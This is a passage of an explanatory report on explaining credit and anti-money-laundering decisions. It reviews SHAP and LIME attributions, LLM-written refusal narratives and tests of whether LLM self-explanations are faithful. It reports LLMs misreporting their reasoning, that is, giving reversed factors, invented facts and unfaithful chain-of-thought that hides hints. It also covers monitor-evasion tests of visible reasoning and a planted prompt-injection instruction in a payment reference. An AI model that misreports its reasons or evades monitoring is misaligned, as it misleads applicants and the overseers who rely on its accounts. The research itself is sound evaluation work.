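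Later studies also find that SHAP and LIME disagree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ordered them quite differently. Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. These rankings cover all borrowers together, so they do not show how often the two methods would give the same applicant different reasons.

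*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares SHAP rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept roughly the same rank, while the ranks of the others varied a lot. The study advises lenders to scrutinize unstable inputs more closely before using them in explanations to customers. This suggests that the first reason in a notice deserves more confidence than the fourth.

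However, two models may refuse the same person for different reasons, and a good explanation tool should then give a different answer for each. Blattner and colleagues also found that grouping related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, removed most disagreements among the better tools.

### Reasons an applicant cannot use

Even the best tool in the FinRegLab test named four changes that won approval for only 15% of refused applicants under the complex models. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) examines this problem by scoring each input by the share of feasible changes to that input alone that would lead to approval. In its example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1, and age scores 0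 because she cannot change it.

The score was applied to three public lending datasets, one of which contains 5,842 records of home equity credit lines. On that dataset, 77% of SHAP explanations and 93% of LIME explanations for a logistic regression included no input that could reverse the refusal if it alone were changed.

Those figures make the methods look worse than they are, because 59% of the refused applicants had no single input that would have got them approved if changed. Of all refused applicants, 22% could not get approved whatever they changed, and 37% had to change at least two things. SHAP found a useful input for 23%, while a perfect method would have found one for 41%. That is still a poor result for anyone who hopes applicants can learn from a notice how to qualify.

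A list of reasons also omits how far, and in which direction, an input has to change. Using a tree-based model on another dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant earning $4,100 a month who could get approved if her income fell by at least $581, but not if it rose. If "monthly income" were listed as a reason for her denial, she would naturally think she needed to earn more.

They suggest giving applicants only the inputs that could change the result, and withholding explanations from people whose refusal nothing can change. A US lender could not do that, because Regulation B entitles applicants to the actual reasons whether or not they can act on them. The scores would work better as a supplement to the notice, or as a check before launch on how many people a model would refuse with no way to change the result.

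### The case for simpler models

Some of these difficulties disappear if the lender uses an additive model, such as the four-factor scorecard. Nair and colleagues show that such a model has no joint effects to split, so a clerk can check each contribution by subtraction.

Restrictions do not always make a model less accurate, although that is the usual objection to simpler models. In the same paper, the researchers required their neural network to treat more late payments and more inquiries as signs of higher risk, never lower, and a longer credit history as a sign of lower risk. On new data, it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, against 78.7% for a network without these restrictions. The data were simulated to resemble real lending, which may have favored sensible restrictions, and the restricted network still needed Shapley's formula. But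 a similar restriction on income would prevent a model from approving someone only after a pay cut.

Blattner and colleagues warn against reading their results as an argument against complex models, since a person's finances are interconnected however simple the model is. They add that more advanced models may identify people who would repay but whom older models reject, and that the better SHAP tools did at least as well on complex models as on the simple one in the lookalike test. They also acknowledge that they did not evaluate the benefits of inherently interpretable models, so their study cannot show that the extra accuracy is worth the loss.

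*Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) presents a way to compare two applicants exactly under a model built from boosted decision trees, which answers the complaint that explanations of such models are only estimates. Over 2,060 comparisons, the results were accurate to about 14 decimal places. Someone still has to choose the second applicant, though, and that choice changed the leading reason for about a third of refusals in the simulation.

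An additive model does not solve that problem either. The logistic regression on home equity loans, for example, left most refused applicants without a useful reason. Additive models have the narrower advantage of containing no joint effects that an explanation could hide. For an ordinary car loan, that seems worth a small loss of accuracy, and a lender that wants a more complex model should have to show a clear gain in accuracy on its own applicants.

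The bank could also take a middle course and allow joint effects only between a few chosen pairs of factors. It could then tell the LLM that short credit history and high utilization count only in combination, which the contributions of 2 and 2 don't show.

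## Tests of narratives an LLM writes about another system's decision

An LLM that turns attributions into prose can misstate them, even when the attributions describe the model correctly. Testers can measure these misstatements more directly than errors in the attributions, because they can compare the prose with the numbers the bank gave the LLM.

### Auditing a narrative claim by claim

Most researchers use much the same pipeline. SHAP or a similar method divides a model's score among the inputs. Software then puts the few largest contributions in a prompt, along with the applicant's data, the predicted probability and instructions on content and style, and the LLM writes the narrative. Selecting only the largest contributions discards some of the evidence. In Pratama and Tseng's *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the four factors given to the LLM made up, on average, 72% of an applicant's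 total attribution.

Van den Bulck and colleagues look for three kinds of claim in the finished text. A value claim, such as "you asked for a 48-month loan", has to match the applicant's file. A direction claim, such as "the length of the loan counted against you", has to match the sign of the attribution. A rank claim, such as "this was the most important factor", has to match the order of the attributions by size. They score each kind separately:

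accuracy = correct claims ÷ (factors checked − factors with no such claim in the text)

The formula doesn't count factors the LLM leaves out, so an LLM could score 100% by making a single true claim. Testers therefore also need to record whether the narrative includes every supplied factor.

Pratama and Tseng publish a narrative short enough to check by hand. Their credit model gave a 94% chance of default to a 34-year-old renter who earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow the same amount for a business venture. Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model from 2023 with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote the narrative. The table breaks the narrative into claims and omits its closing recommendation to monitor the borrower.

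| What Phi-2 wrote | Kind of claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Value | 94% chance of default | Correct |
| Home ownership status raises the risk | Direction | Renting raised it | Correct |
| Income raises the risk | Direction | Lowered it (−0.057) | Reversed |
| The venture purpose raises the risk | Direction | Lowered it (−0.072) | Reversed |
| Age raises the risk | Direction | Lowered it slightly (−0.009), and was not one of the four supplied factors | Reversed, and not supplied |
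| The venture purpose sets this case apart | Rank, by implication | The loan amount was the largest factor (+0.330) | Wrong |
| Income and housing resemble those in other high-risk cases | Comparison | The prompt described no other cases | Nothing to check it against |
| Nothing about the loan amount | Omission | Roughly three times as large as the next factor | Main factor missing |

Phi-2 gave the wrong direction for three of the four factors it named and left out the one that best explains the prediction, the applicant's request to borrow a full year's income. The prompt had stated whether each supplied factor increased or decreased the risk, so it contained the correct directions for income and the venture purpose. Pratama and Tseng think Phi-2 relied more on general associations about credit, such as that ventures are risky, than on the numbers. Such associations are a poor guide to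 this credit model, in which income raised the risk for about half of the applicants examined and lowered it for the rest.

This is one narrative by a small, old model, and Pratama and Tseng do not derive an error rate from it. But it shows that an LLM told to use only the supplied factors may still use others.

### Error rates for five LLMs

The best source for error rates is the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues. Besides the German loan applicants, they gave the same five LLMs the same task for Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law school applicants, using 100 people from each group for whom a model had made an unfavorable prediction. A separate LLM extracted the claims without seeing the right answers. The table gives the share of claims that were correct across all four datasets.

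| LLM | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five LLMs copied values fairly well. They differed much more on direction, which matters most to someone trying to understand a refusal.

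If 98.6% of direction claims are correct and each letter makes three, between about 1.4% and 4.2% of letters contain at least one reversed factor, depending on how often errors occur in the same letter. A bank that sent 10,000 letters would therefore send roughly 140 to 420 with this mistake. Newer models may well do better, but a bank would have to measure that on its own letters.

In 86% of the direction errors, the LLM presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision. The weakest models made this error with more than half of the helpful factors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In an American refusal letter, such a statement would be a false principal reason.

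A lender can avoid much of this by changing which factors it gives the LLM. The researchers chose the three largest SHAP values regardless of sign, so the prompts often included factors in the person's favor. An American notice needs only the factors that counted against the applicant, and an LLM that never receives the others is less likely to misuse them. But the LLM does need at least one factor that counted against the person. The student model flagged anyone with more than a 10% chance of failing, and for a third of the students it flagged, all three of the largest factors pointed toward passing. Two of the LLMs then invented problems, telling students who had never failed a class, "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

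### Differences between social groups

An LLM can treat everyone alike and still make more mistakes about one group. On the German data, GPT-4o mini tended to name the applicant's checking account as the most important factor whether or not it was. The account was the top factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so GPT-4o mini identified the top factor correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women.

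Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for the causes of such differences by generating several versions of each narrative. One prompt included the person's protected attributes, such as sex, age or race, another left them out, and others changed one attribute and kept everything else the same. They found 59 statistically significant differences: 19 in faithfulness, 34 in what the narratives covered and 6 in tone.

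None of the 19 faithfulness differences involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for a gap to appear. Withholding protected attributes did not solve the problem for the other three LLMs, because ordinary data about work or finances triggered the errors. For example, GPT-4o mini often described Saudi employees' one to five years of work experience as a weakness, although it counted in their favor. More women than men had experience in that range, so the error affected women more often and would do so even if the LLM did not know anyone's sex.

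Using a better model, however, did not fix the differences in coverage and tone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for half of the coverage differences. When the prompt included race, the model added a statement that race and gender had played no part to 38% of the narratives for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. Because the narratives were limited to 250 words, the statement displaced information about the applicant's own case. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the secondary factors when the prompt included race and 28% when it did not. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls, and changing a girl's recorded sex to male lowered the tone to the boys' level. Leaving such attributes out of the prompt removed most of the differences in coverage and tone.

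The researchers found no significant differences between groups when they used the two best models and withheld the attributes, but with 100 people per dataset, they could have missed smaller differences. Some banks may also find this solution hard to adopt because both models are commercial services. A bank that wants to keep customer data on its own computers may have to use a smaller model that makes more errors.

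The study was also limited to one prompt design and to English, and it measured tone by counting positive and negative words from a list made for product reviews. The LLM that extracted the claims made a mistake in 6 of the 100 narratives the researchers checked by hand, though they also checked the extractions behind every significant difference.

### When a true reason leaves the applicant refused

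A narrative can pass all of these checks and still mislead the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it. An LLM given the rules and the application wrote that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation, but it didn't mention the home. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

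Arunkumar gives the exact condition for this, defining a reason as a set of facts that is enough to force a refusal and has no smaller part that would be enough. An explanation can lead to approval only if it cites at least one fact from every reason. In the housing case the reasons are {assets} and {home}, which share no facts, so citing only one of them cannot lead to approval.

A refusal letter can sometimes give only one of several reasons and still show the applicant how to get the loan. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has no guarantor and either uses most of their card limits or is new in their job. An applicant with all three problems has two reasons against her, {card use, no guarantor} and {new job, no guarantor}. If the letter gives only the first, she can still get the loan by finding a guarantor, because that removes both reasons.

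The study used seven sets of rules, three for American public benefits and four for access to computer systems. Because the rules were fully known, a program could work out whether any change to the facts an explanation cited would reverse the decision. Twenty LLMs wrote 141,750 explanations. On refusals with several reasons, the explanations passed this test at very different rates:

| LLMs | Explanations that could lead to approval |
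|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70%, depending on the model |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| 5 frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92–99% |

The frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did well on most refusals. Their average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons, and the weakest scored 76%. Four open models scored between 40% and 77% with little or no reasoning before answering, and between 89% and 99% with more.

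Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal the problem. Arunkumar scored each check on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the check always rates a working explanation above a failing one. Checking for a true reason scored 0.49. Three LLM judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct, and gave 84–89% of the explanations one of the top two ratings. When asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92. The third judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored only 0.67, so a lender that relies on an LLM judge would first need to test it on cases with known answers.

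Telling an LLM to name every rule behind the refusal raised the pass rate of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by between 14 and 61 percentage points. Asking it what the person would need to change made almost no difference to the pass rates of the three small models tested this way. Those three did best, averaging 95%, when the prompt already contained every reason.

The pass rates overstate how often the explanations work, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would help, even one that the LLM did not suggest. When a program made the changes that the three small models proposed, only 17–21% of the explanations led to approval. A bank can test advice this way, whereas an applicant would have to spend months following it to learn whether it works.

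None of the seven sets of rules came from a lender, and a scorecard works differently because it adds everything into one total. The closest match in lending is a list of fixed policies that each lead to a refusal. A US bank that refused someone under two such policies and named only one would probably breach Regulation B, since the notice must include every principal reason. The CFPB's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help is harder to reconcile with these results because, as Arunkumar points out, a notice that follows it can omit a further reason that is enough for a refusal by itself.

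### What readers make of generated narratives

People seem to like these narratives. The best-known work is on SHAPstories, which Martens and colleagues introduced. An LLM writes them from SHAP values. According to Van den Bulck and colleagues, who include Martens, both lay users and experts preferred SHAPstories to the raw SHAP output and found them much easier to understand. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* that readers of SHAPstories summarized an AI system's decisions more accurately than readers who had only SHAP plots.

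They also report that more than 90% of non-experts found such narratives convincing. They credit this figure to the SHAPstories paper in one place and to a paper on explaining graph neural networks in another, so it is unclear which experiment it describes. Either way, it measures plausibility. Phi-2's account of the $92,000 loan is also fluent, and a reader without the attributions would have no reason to doubt it.

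There is less evidence about what readers do with a wrong explanation. Arunkumar cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people relied too much on wrong LLM explanations. The same risk probably applies to a correct but incomplete explanation, because readers can't tell from it that a second reason exists. Arunkumar also cites an experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues in which plain reason codes helped people get a different decision as often as counterfactual explanations did. That experiment used only refusals with a single reason, but it suggests that a bare list may serve applicants better than its dry style implies.

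Neither Van den Bulck and colleagues nor Arunkumar tested narratives on applicants; Arunkumar used language models to simulate readers. A useful experiment would give people some accurate letters and some with one factor reversed, then ask what they would do next. If people found both kinds equally convincing, high satisfaction scores would not be evidence that a bank's letters were accurate.

### Drafts for financial-crime investigators

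There is less public evidence on SAR drafting. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first gave raw case data to models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent for simple cases. In cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, the LLMs invented transactions and conversations even when told not to add anything, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the LLMs had saved. The paper gives no count of these errors.

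The researchers then built a system in which separate LLM agents identify the type of crime, gather evidence, write the draft and check it. Six experienced investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts, on average, 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for time saved. Naik and colleagues divided these ratings by five and concluded that the drafts were 70% complete and saved investigators around 61% of their time. The ratings do not support either figure, because by the same arithmetic a draft that everyone gave the lowest possible rating would be 20% complete. The ratings show that investigators found the drafts fairly complete and moderately useful. The paper does not state how many drafts they read or how many contained something false.

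*SCAFDS* (Uddin, 2026) reports error rates for drafts that GPT-4o wrote from synthetic data. In these drafts, 58% of the values were correct, and 41% of the drafts lacked at least one of five required items, such as the date range. These results are weak evidence of the error rates a bank would see, because the cases were artificial and the study did not compare the drafts with those of another LLM or a person.

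The most informative test comes from OCBC, a bank in Singapore, though it covers internal notes that explain alerts to the bank's analysts and does not cover SARs. The alerts concern money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Zhang and colleagues gave three LLMs the ten largest SHAP values for each of 20 confirmed cases. Evaluators rated each note from 1 to 5 without knowing which LLM had written it.

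| LLM | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Warning signs listed per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.20 | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.55 | 2.80 | 3.55 |

The most accurate LLM listed the fewest warning signs, and the most complete one made more factual errors. Common mistakes included overstating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misunderstanding the ratio of money coming in to money going out. OCBC chose the most accurate LLM, GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the fastest. That seems reasonable for notes that an analyst will follow up, because the analyst can find a missing fact in the file, whereas an invented one may misdirect the whole investigation. In a SAR, however, a missing fact could do as much harm as an invented one.

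All 20 cases were confirmed mules, so the test could not show what the LLMs would write about an innocent customer. The evaluators checked whether each note included the signs of suspicion an analyst would expect, but not whether it included facts in the customer's favor, which is the check needed in the case of the woman with the market stall.

OCBC then used the system for a month. Analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as real cases, compared with 61% under the old rules, and reported that the notes made alerts easier to assess than plots of SHAP values did. The higher rate reflects mainly the new detection model, but the notes may also have raised it, because analysts read a note explaining why each alert looked suspicious before deciding whether it was real. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may influence analysts but did not compare decisions made with and without the notes.

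Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, measured several kinds of error on synthetic alerts. In their tests the LLM also decided what to do with each alert, so it was partly explaining its own decisions.

| Set-up | Inconsistent numbers | Invented policy | Citations to evidence that exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 11% | 14% | 62% |
| LLM with retrieved evidence | 6% | 5% | 96% |
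| LLM with retrieved evidence and tests on altered facts | 3% | 2% | 98% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the LLM the relevant records and policies and requiring it to cite them. Torres and colleagues do not name the LLMs they used, so it is hard to know how the figures would apply to a current model.

None of these studies counted how often an LLM left out an innocent explanation. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of this research, finds that evaluations of LLM investigation tools largely omit tests with people. It also warns that case files can contain text written by the suspect. For example, a launderer could put an instruction to the LLM in a payment reference, and if the LLM followed it, it might write a reassuring draft.

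### Checks after the LLM has written

The simplest safeguard is to use a fixed template instead of an LLM for the final wording. A template cannot invent a job change or an unstable household, but it can produce a false statement if it receives data it was not designed for. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on a money-laundering detection system, describes a template for text in suspicious activity reports. Some alerts rested on a general indicator rather than on particular payments, and for one of these the template produced the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". The developers fixed this by using different wording for each kind of alert. Testing the template once on each kind would have revealed the problem, which is an advantage over an LLM, whose next error may be one nobody has seen before.

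A bank that uses an LLM can check the claims in its narratives. Pratama and Tseng propose three tests: every factor named must be one that the LLM received, its direction must match the attribution, and the largest factor must appear. If a narrative fails any of them, the bank sends a template instead. Phi-2's narrative fails all three. Pratama and Tseng have not tried the tests on a large sample, and they describe them as nearly free, which probably underestimates the difficulty, because a person or a program has to work out what each sentence of free prose asserts. The LLM that did this for Van den Bulck and colleagues made mistakes in about 6% of narratives, which is more than the share in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 is likely to have reversed a factor. A checker like that would also stop many good letters. These false alarms would do little harm, since the bank would send a correct template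 instead, but any errors the checker missed would still reach applicants.

Advice is easier to check, at least when the bank owns the decision system and can rerun it with the suggested change. Arunkumar's results suggest that a bank should not send advice without this check, especially if it uses a small model.

Rerunning the LLM without some of the evidence it cited can also show whether that evidence matters to what it writes. Torres and colleagues removed an important piece of evidence and checked whether the LLM stopped citing it and adjusted its conclusion. Their full system did so in 76% of cases, compared with 57% for retrieval alone. They also used a program that rejected drafts with nonexistent citations or inconsistent figures and sent them back for correction. They appear to have applied it to every version they tested, so their results do not show how many errors it removed.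 Naik and colleagues describe an LLM that checks each SAR draft against the case data, but they do not report how many mistakes it found.

All of these systems ultimately rely on human approval, the safeguard with the least evidence behind it. OCBC's staff rate the notes from time to time, and investigators edit the drafts from Co-Investigator AI, but neither study measured how many errors the reviewers caught. Errors are easy to miss. If 3 letters in 100 contain a reversed factor, a clerk will read dozens of correct letters before reaching a wrong one, and it will look like the others unless the clerk compares it with the numbers. A bank could test this by adding letters with known errors to the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk catches. It could test investigators in the same way by removing the market stall from a draft, leaving it in the file, and checking whether they notice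 the omission.

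## Tests of LLMs explaining their own decisions

If the bank gives the woman's whole file to an LLM and asks whether to grant the car loan, the LLM returns a decision and a paragraph of reasons, but there is no scorecard to check the reasons against. Testers have to change what the LLM reads and see what happens to the decision.

### Changing one fact and asking again

Suppose the LLM refuses the woman and writes that her income is too low for the loan. An LLM may not give the same answer every time, so the bank can submit the same application 100 times, then another 100 times with one fact changed. The results in this example are invented.

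| Version of the application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 94 |
| Income raised by half | 91 |
| Card use lowered from 85% to 25% of her limits | 12 |
| Missed payments removed | 70 |

The explanation implies that a higher income would have helped her, but raising her income changed the number of refusals by only three in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Lowering her card use reversed most of the refusals. The LLM's explanation was therefore plausible but unfaithful, and card use is a better reason for the bank to give her.

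The same test works for alerts. If an LLM closes the alert on her cash deposits and cites the registration of her market stall, a tester can delete the registration and see whether the LLM still closes the alert.

As with a scoring model, changing one fact at a time can miss a cause when either of two factors is enough for a refusal. Editing a file can also introduce contradictions. If the tester lowers the card-use figure but leaves the large balances in the attached credit report, the LLM may be reacting to the contradiction rather than to the lower figure.

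It would take less work to ask the LLM what would have changed its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that the changes proposed by frontier models nearly always reversed the decision but were far larger than necessary. An LLM might write that it would have approved the woman if she had earned twice as much, owed nothing on her cards and found a guarantor. That could well be true, but she would not learn from it which of the three changes mattered.

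Small changes that would reverse a decision seem to be harder for LLMs to identify. In Torres and colleagues' tests on synthetic money-laundering alerts, the changes the LLM proposed reversed the outcome in only 41% of cases when it had retrieved evidence, and in 58% when the system also checked its proposals. An investigator who wants to know which missing document would settle a case would therefore often get the wrong answer.

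### Stated factors and measured influence in lending

Another approach is to measure how much each input influences the LLM's decisions and compare that with the LLM's own explanation. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) did this for four small open models on three financial prediction tasks: which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which loans borrowers would repay, and which Hong Kong finance workers would let their licenses lapse.

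The researchers treated each LLM like an ordinary scoring model that takes a list of facts and returns a probability. They calculated SHAP values for 250 cases per task and used them to check whether higher values of an input tended to raise the LLM's probability, lower it or do neither. Separately, they gave the LLM the name of each input and asked whether its effect would be positive, negative or neutral. The table shows how often the LLM's answer matched the SHAP result when it also had to give a short reason. Random guessing would match about 33% of the time.

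| LLM | Loan repayment (12 inputs) | Bankruptcy (20 inputs) | License expiry (15 inputs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 65% | 40% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 30% | 53% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 20% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25% | 30% | 33% | 29% |

These are poor results, and the mismatches included some of the most influential inputs. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the LLMs judged the inputs by their names, treating anything called "cash" or "profit" as good. They suggest replacing the names with neutral codes in the prompt and restoring them afterwards.

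The wording of the question may also have lowered the scores. In the bankruptcy task, a "positive" effect made bankruptcy more likely, but an LLM could easily take "positive" to mean good for the company. For loan repayment the two meanings coincide, and three of the four models did clearly better than chance. The LLMs also answered without seeing a particular case, so the test concerned their general beliefs. An LLM that is wrong about debt in general might still explain one refusal correctly, or the reverse.

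An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. All three LLMs tested wrote that a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. For Gemma-2-9B, however, the SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its estimate of repayment. A bank using that model could tell a rejected applicant that her debts were too high when they had counted in her favor. The comparison covered only two inputs, and what the three models wrote about the other one, the grade LendingClub gave each loan, was consistent with their SHAP values.

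SHAP has the same limitations here as with any other credit model, so some of these mismatches may come from SHAP itself. Using it on an LLM also takes a lot of computation. With 21 inputs, the researchers needed about 440 model calls for each loan, which would come to 4.4 million calls for 10,000 refused applicants.

The models in both studies date from 2024, and the best of them predicted repayment less well than an ordinary machine-learning model. No bank should use them to make lending decisions, so the agreement figures are weak evidence about frontier models. The figures do show that an LLM can state a sensible rule about credit while its estimates follow a different one.

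*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a stronger system, an LLM fine-tuned to approve or refuse mortgages. It predicted nearly as well as a leading machine-learning method and better than GPT-5. Expert underwriters and prospective borrowers rated its explanations higher than an untuned LLM's on clarity, trust and relevance to risk. Those ratings measure plausibility, because an underwriter can judge whether a reason is a good one for refusing a mortgage but not whether the model refused the mortgage for that reason.

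### Whether an explanation helps predict the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the LLM will decide about a similar person, as a faithful explanation should. This test does not require measuring each input's influence.

They show a second LLM, the predictor, one person's details and the first LLM's decision. The predictor then has to guess what the first LLM will decide about another person who differs in at most two respects. It guesses once without the first LLM's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

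gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation raises accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a gain of 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. None of the tasks was a lending decision, but one was to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, and another concerned the results of a bank's marketing campaign. Every model's explanations helped on average, by 11% to 37%. This is the best evidence that self-explanations contain information about how an LLM decides.

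Another model could have supplied much of that information, though. When the researchers replaced an explanation with one by an unrelated model that had reached the same decision, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, it fell from 30.2% to 28.0%. An LLM's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about that LLM that other models' explanations lack, but most of the benefit comes from a sensible account of why anyone might have made that decision.

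Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors guessed wrong after reading it. This happened in 6.4% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest model they list. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, even though the numbers were still equal.

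A lender would worry most about explanations that hide the influence of sex or race. On the income task, changes in those characteristics did not make misleading explanations more common, while changes in education made them roughly one and a half times as likely. The LLMs seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than a habit of hiding the influence of sex or race. However, the scores are averages, and accurate explanations given to other applicants do not help someone whose letter is among the misleading 6%.

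### Planting a hint

The best-known test of visible reasoning is in Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switched to C, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. A similar test for lending could add a note to the woman's file that the branch manager expects a refusal, then check whether the LLM's reasons mention the note.

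Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when hints had changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The models' unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than their faithful reasoning, so a lender should not take length as a sign that an explanation is faithful. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved these rates only modestly before the gains leveled off.

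Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers, and training method mattered more than model size. They acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% of those that exploited a model's tendency to stay consistent with an earlier answer. This is a bad sign for a bank whose files contain colleagues' comments and earlier decisions, which could act as similar hints.

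Using a simple keyword search, Young also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that models systematically suppress the information. They may also just keep their answers short and leave out how they got there, as people often do. Either way, the applicant receives something like the final answer, so if a bank tests the faithfulness of the reasoning and then mails a summary of it, the test doesn't show whether the summary is faithful.

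All of these percentages depend on how acknowledgments are judged. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods of judging to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. It is therefore reasonable to compare the rates for Young's 12 models with one another, but not with Anthropic's 25%.

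Some researchers think the test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an omitted hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete, because an LLM does many calculations in parallel and any short account of them has to leave things out. In the paper's 2026 version, many of the explanations that the test classed as unfaithful were faithful by other measures, including more than half for some models. Giving models more room to write raised the share of hints they mentioned to as much as 90% in some settings.

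That is a fair defense of visible reasoning in general, but it does not help a US lender much. A refusal notice has to include every principal reason, so leaving out the one that changed the decision is a breach, whether the notice is called unfaithful or merely incomplete. The finding about space is still useful, because a bank could let the LLM reason at length and extract the reasons afterwards instead of asking for two sentences.

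Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models would give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify each answer differently. Models trained to reason at length did better, but were still not entirely faithful. A bank could easily run a similar test by asking "Should we approve this loan?" in one run and "Should we refuse this loan?" in another. If the LLM answers no to both and gives good reasons each time, its explanations do not describe a stable basis for its decision.

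### Visible reasoning in the newest models

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what the leading AI developers had disclosed by mid-October. It distinguishes three ways visible reasoning can mislead, each of which needs its own test.

| What goes wrong | Test | Applied to the car loan |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM settles on an answer first and makes up the reasoning to fit | Plant a cue and see whether the reasoning mentions it | Add the branch manager's note |
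| Writing the text helps the LLM calculate, but the words do not describe the calculation | Cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as it should | Change "heavy card use" to "light card use" in the reasoning and let the LLM finish |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | Paraphrase it and see whether the decisions get worse |

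No leading developer publishes results for all three, and the published results are mixed. Anthropic's internal scores still show some unfaithful reasoning in every model, but less in the more powerful ones. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than the company's past models, although Argon's reasoning remained legible and it was no better than an earlier Gemini at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning.

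The clearest decline is at OpenAI, whose *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its visible reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, an instruction a bank would have no reason to give. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and judged Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor.

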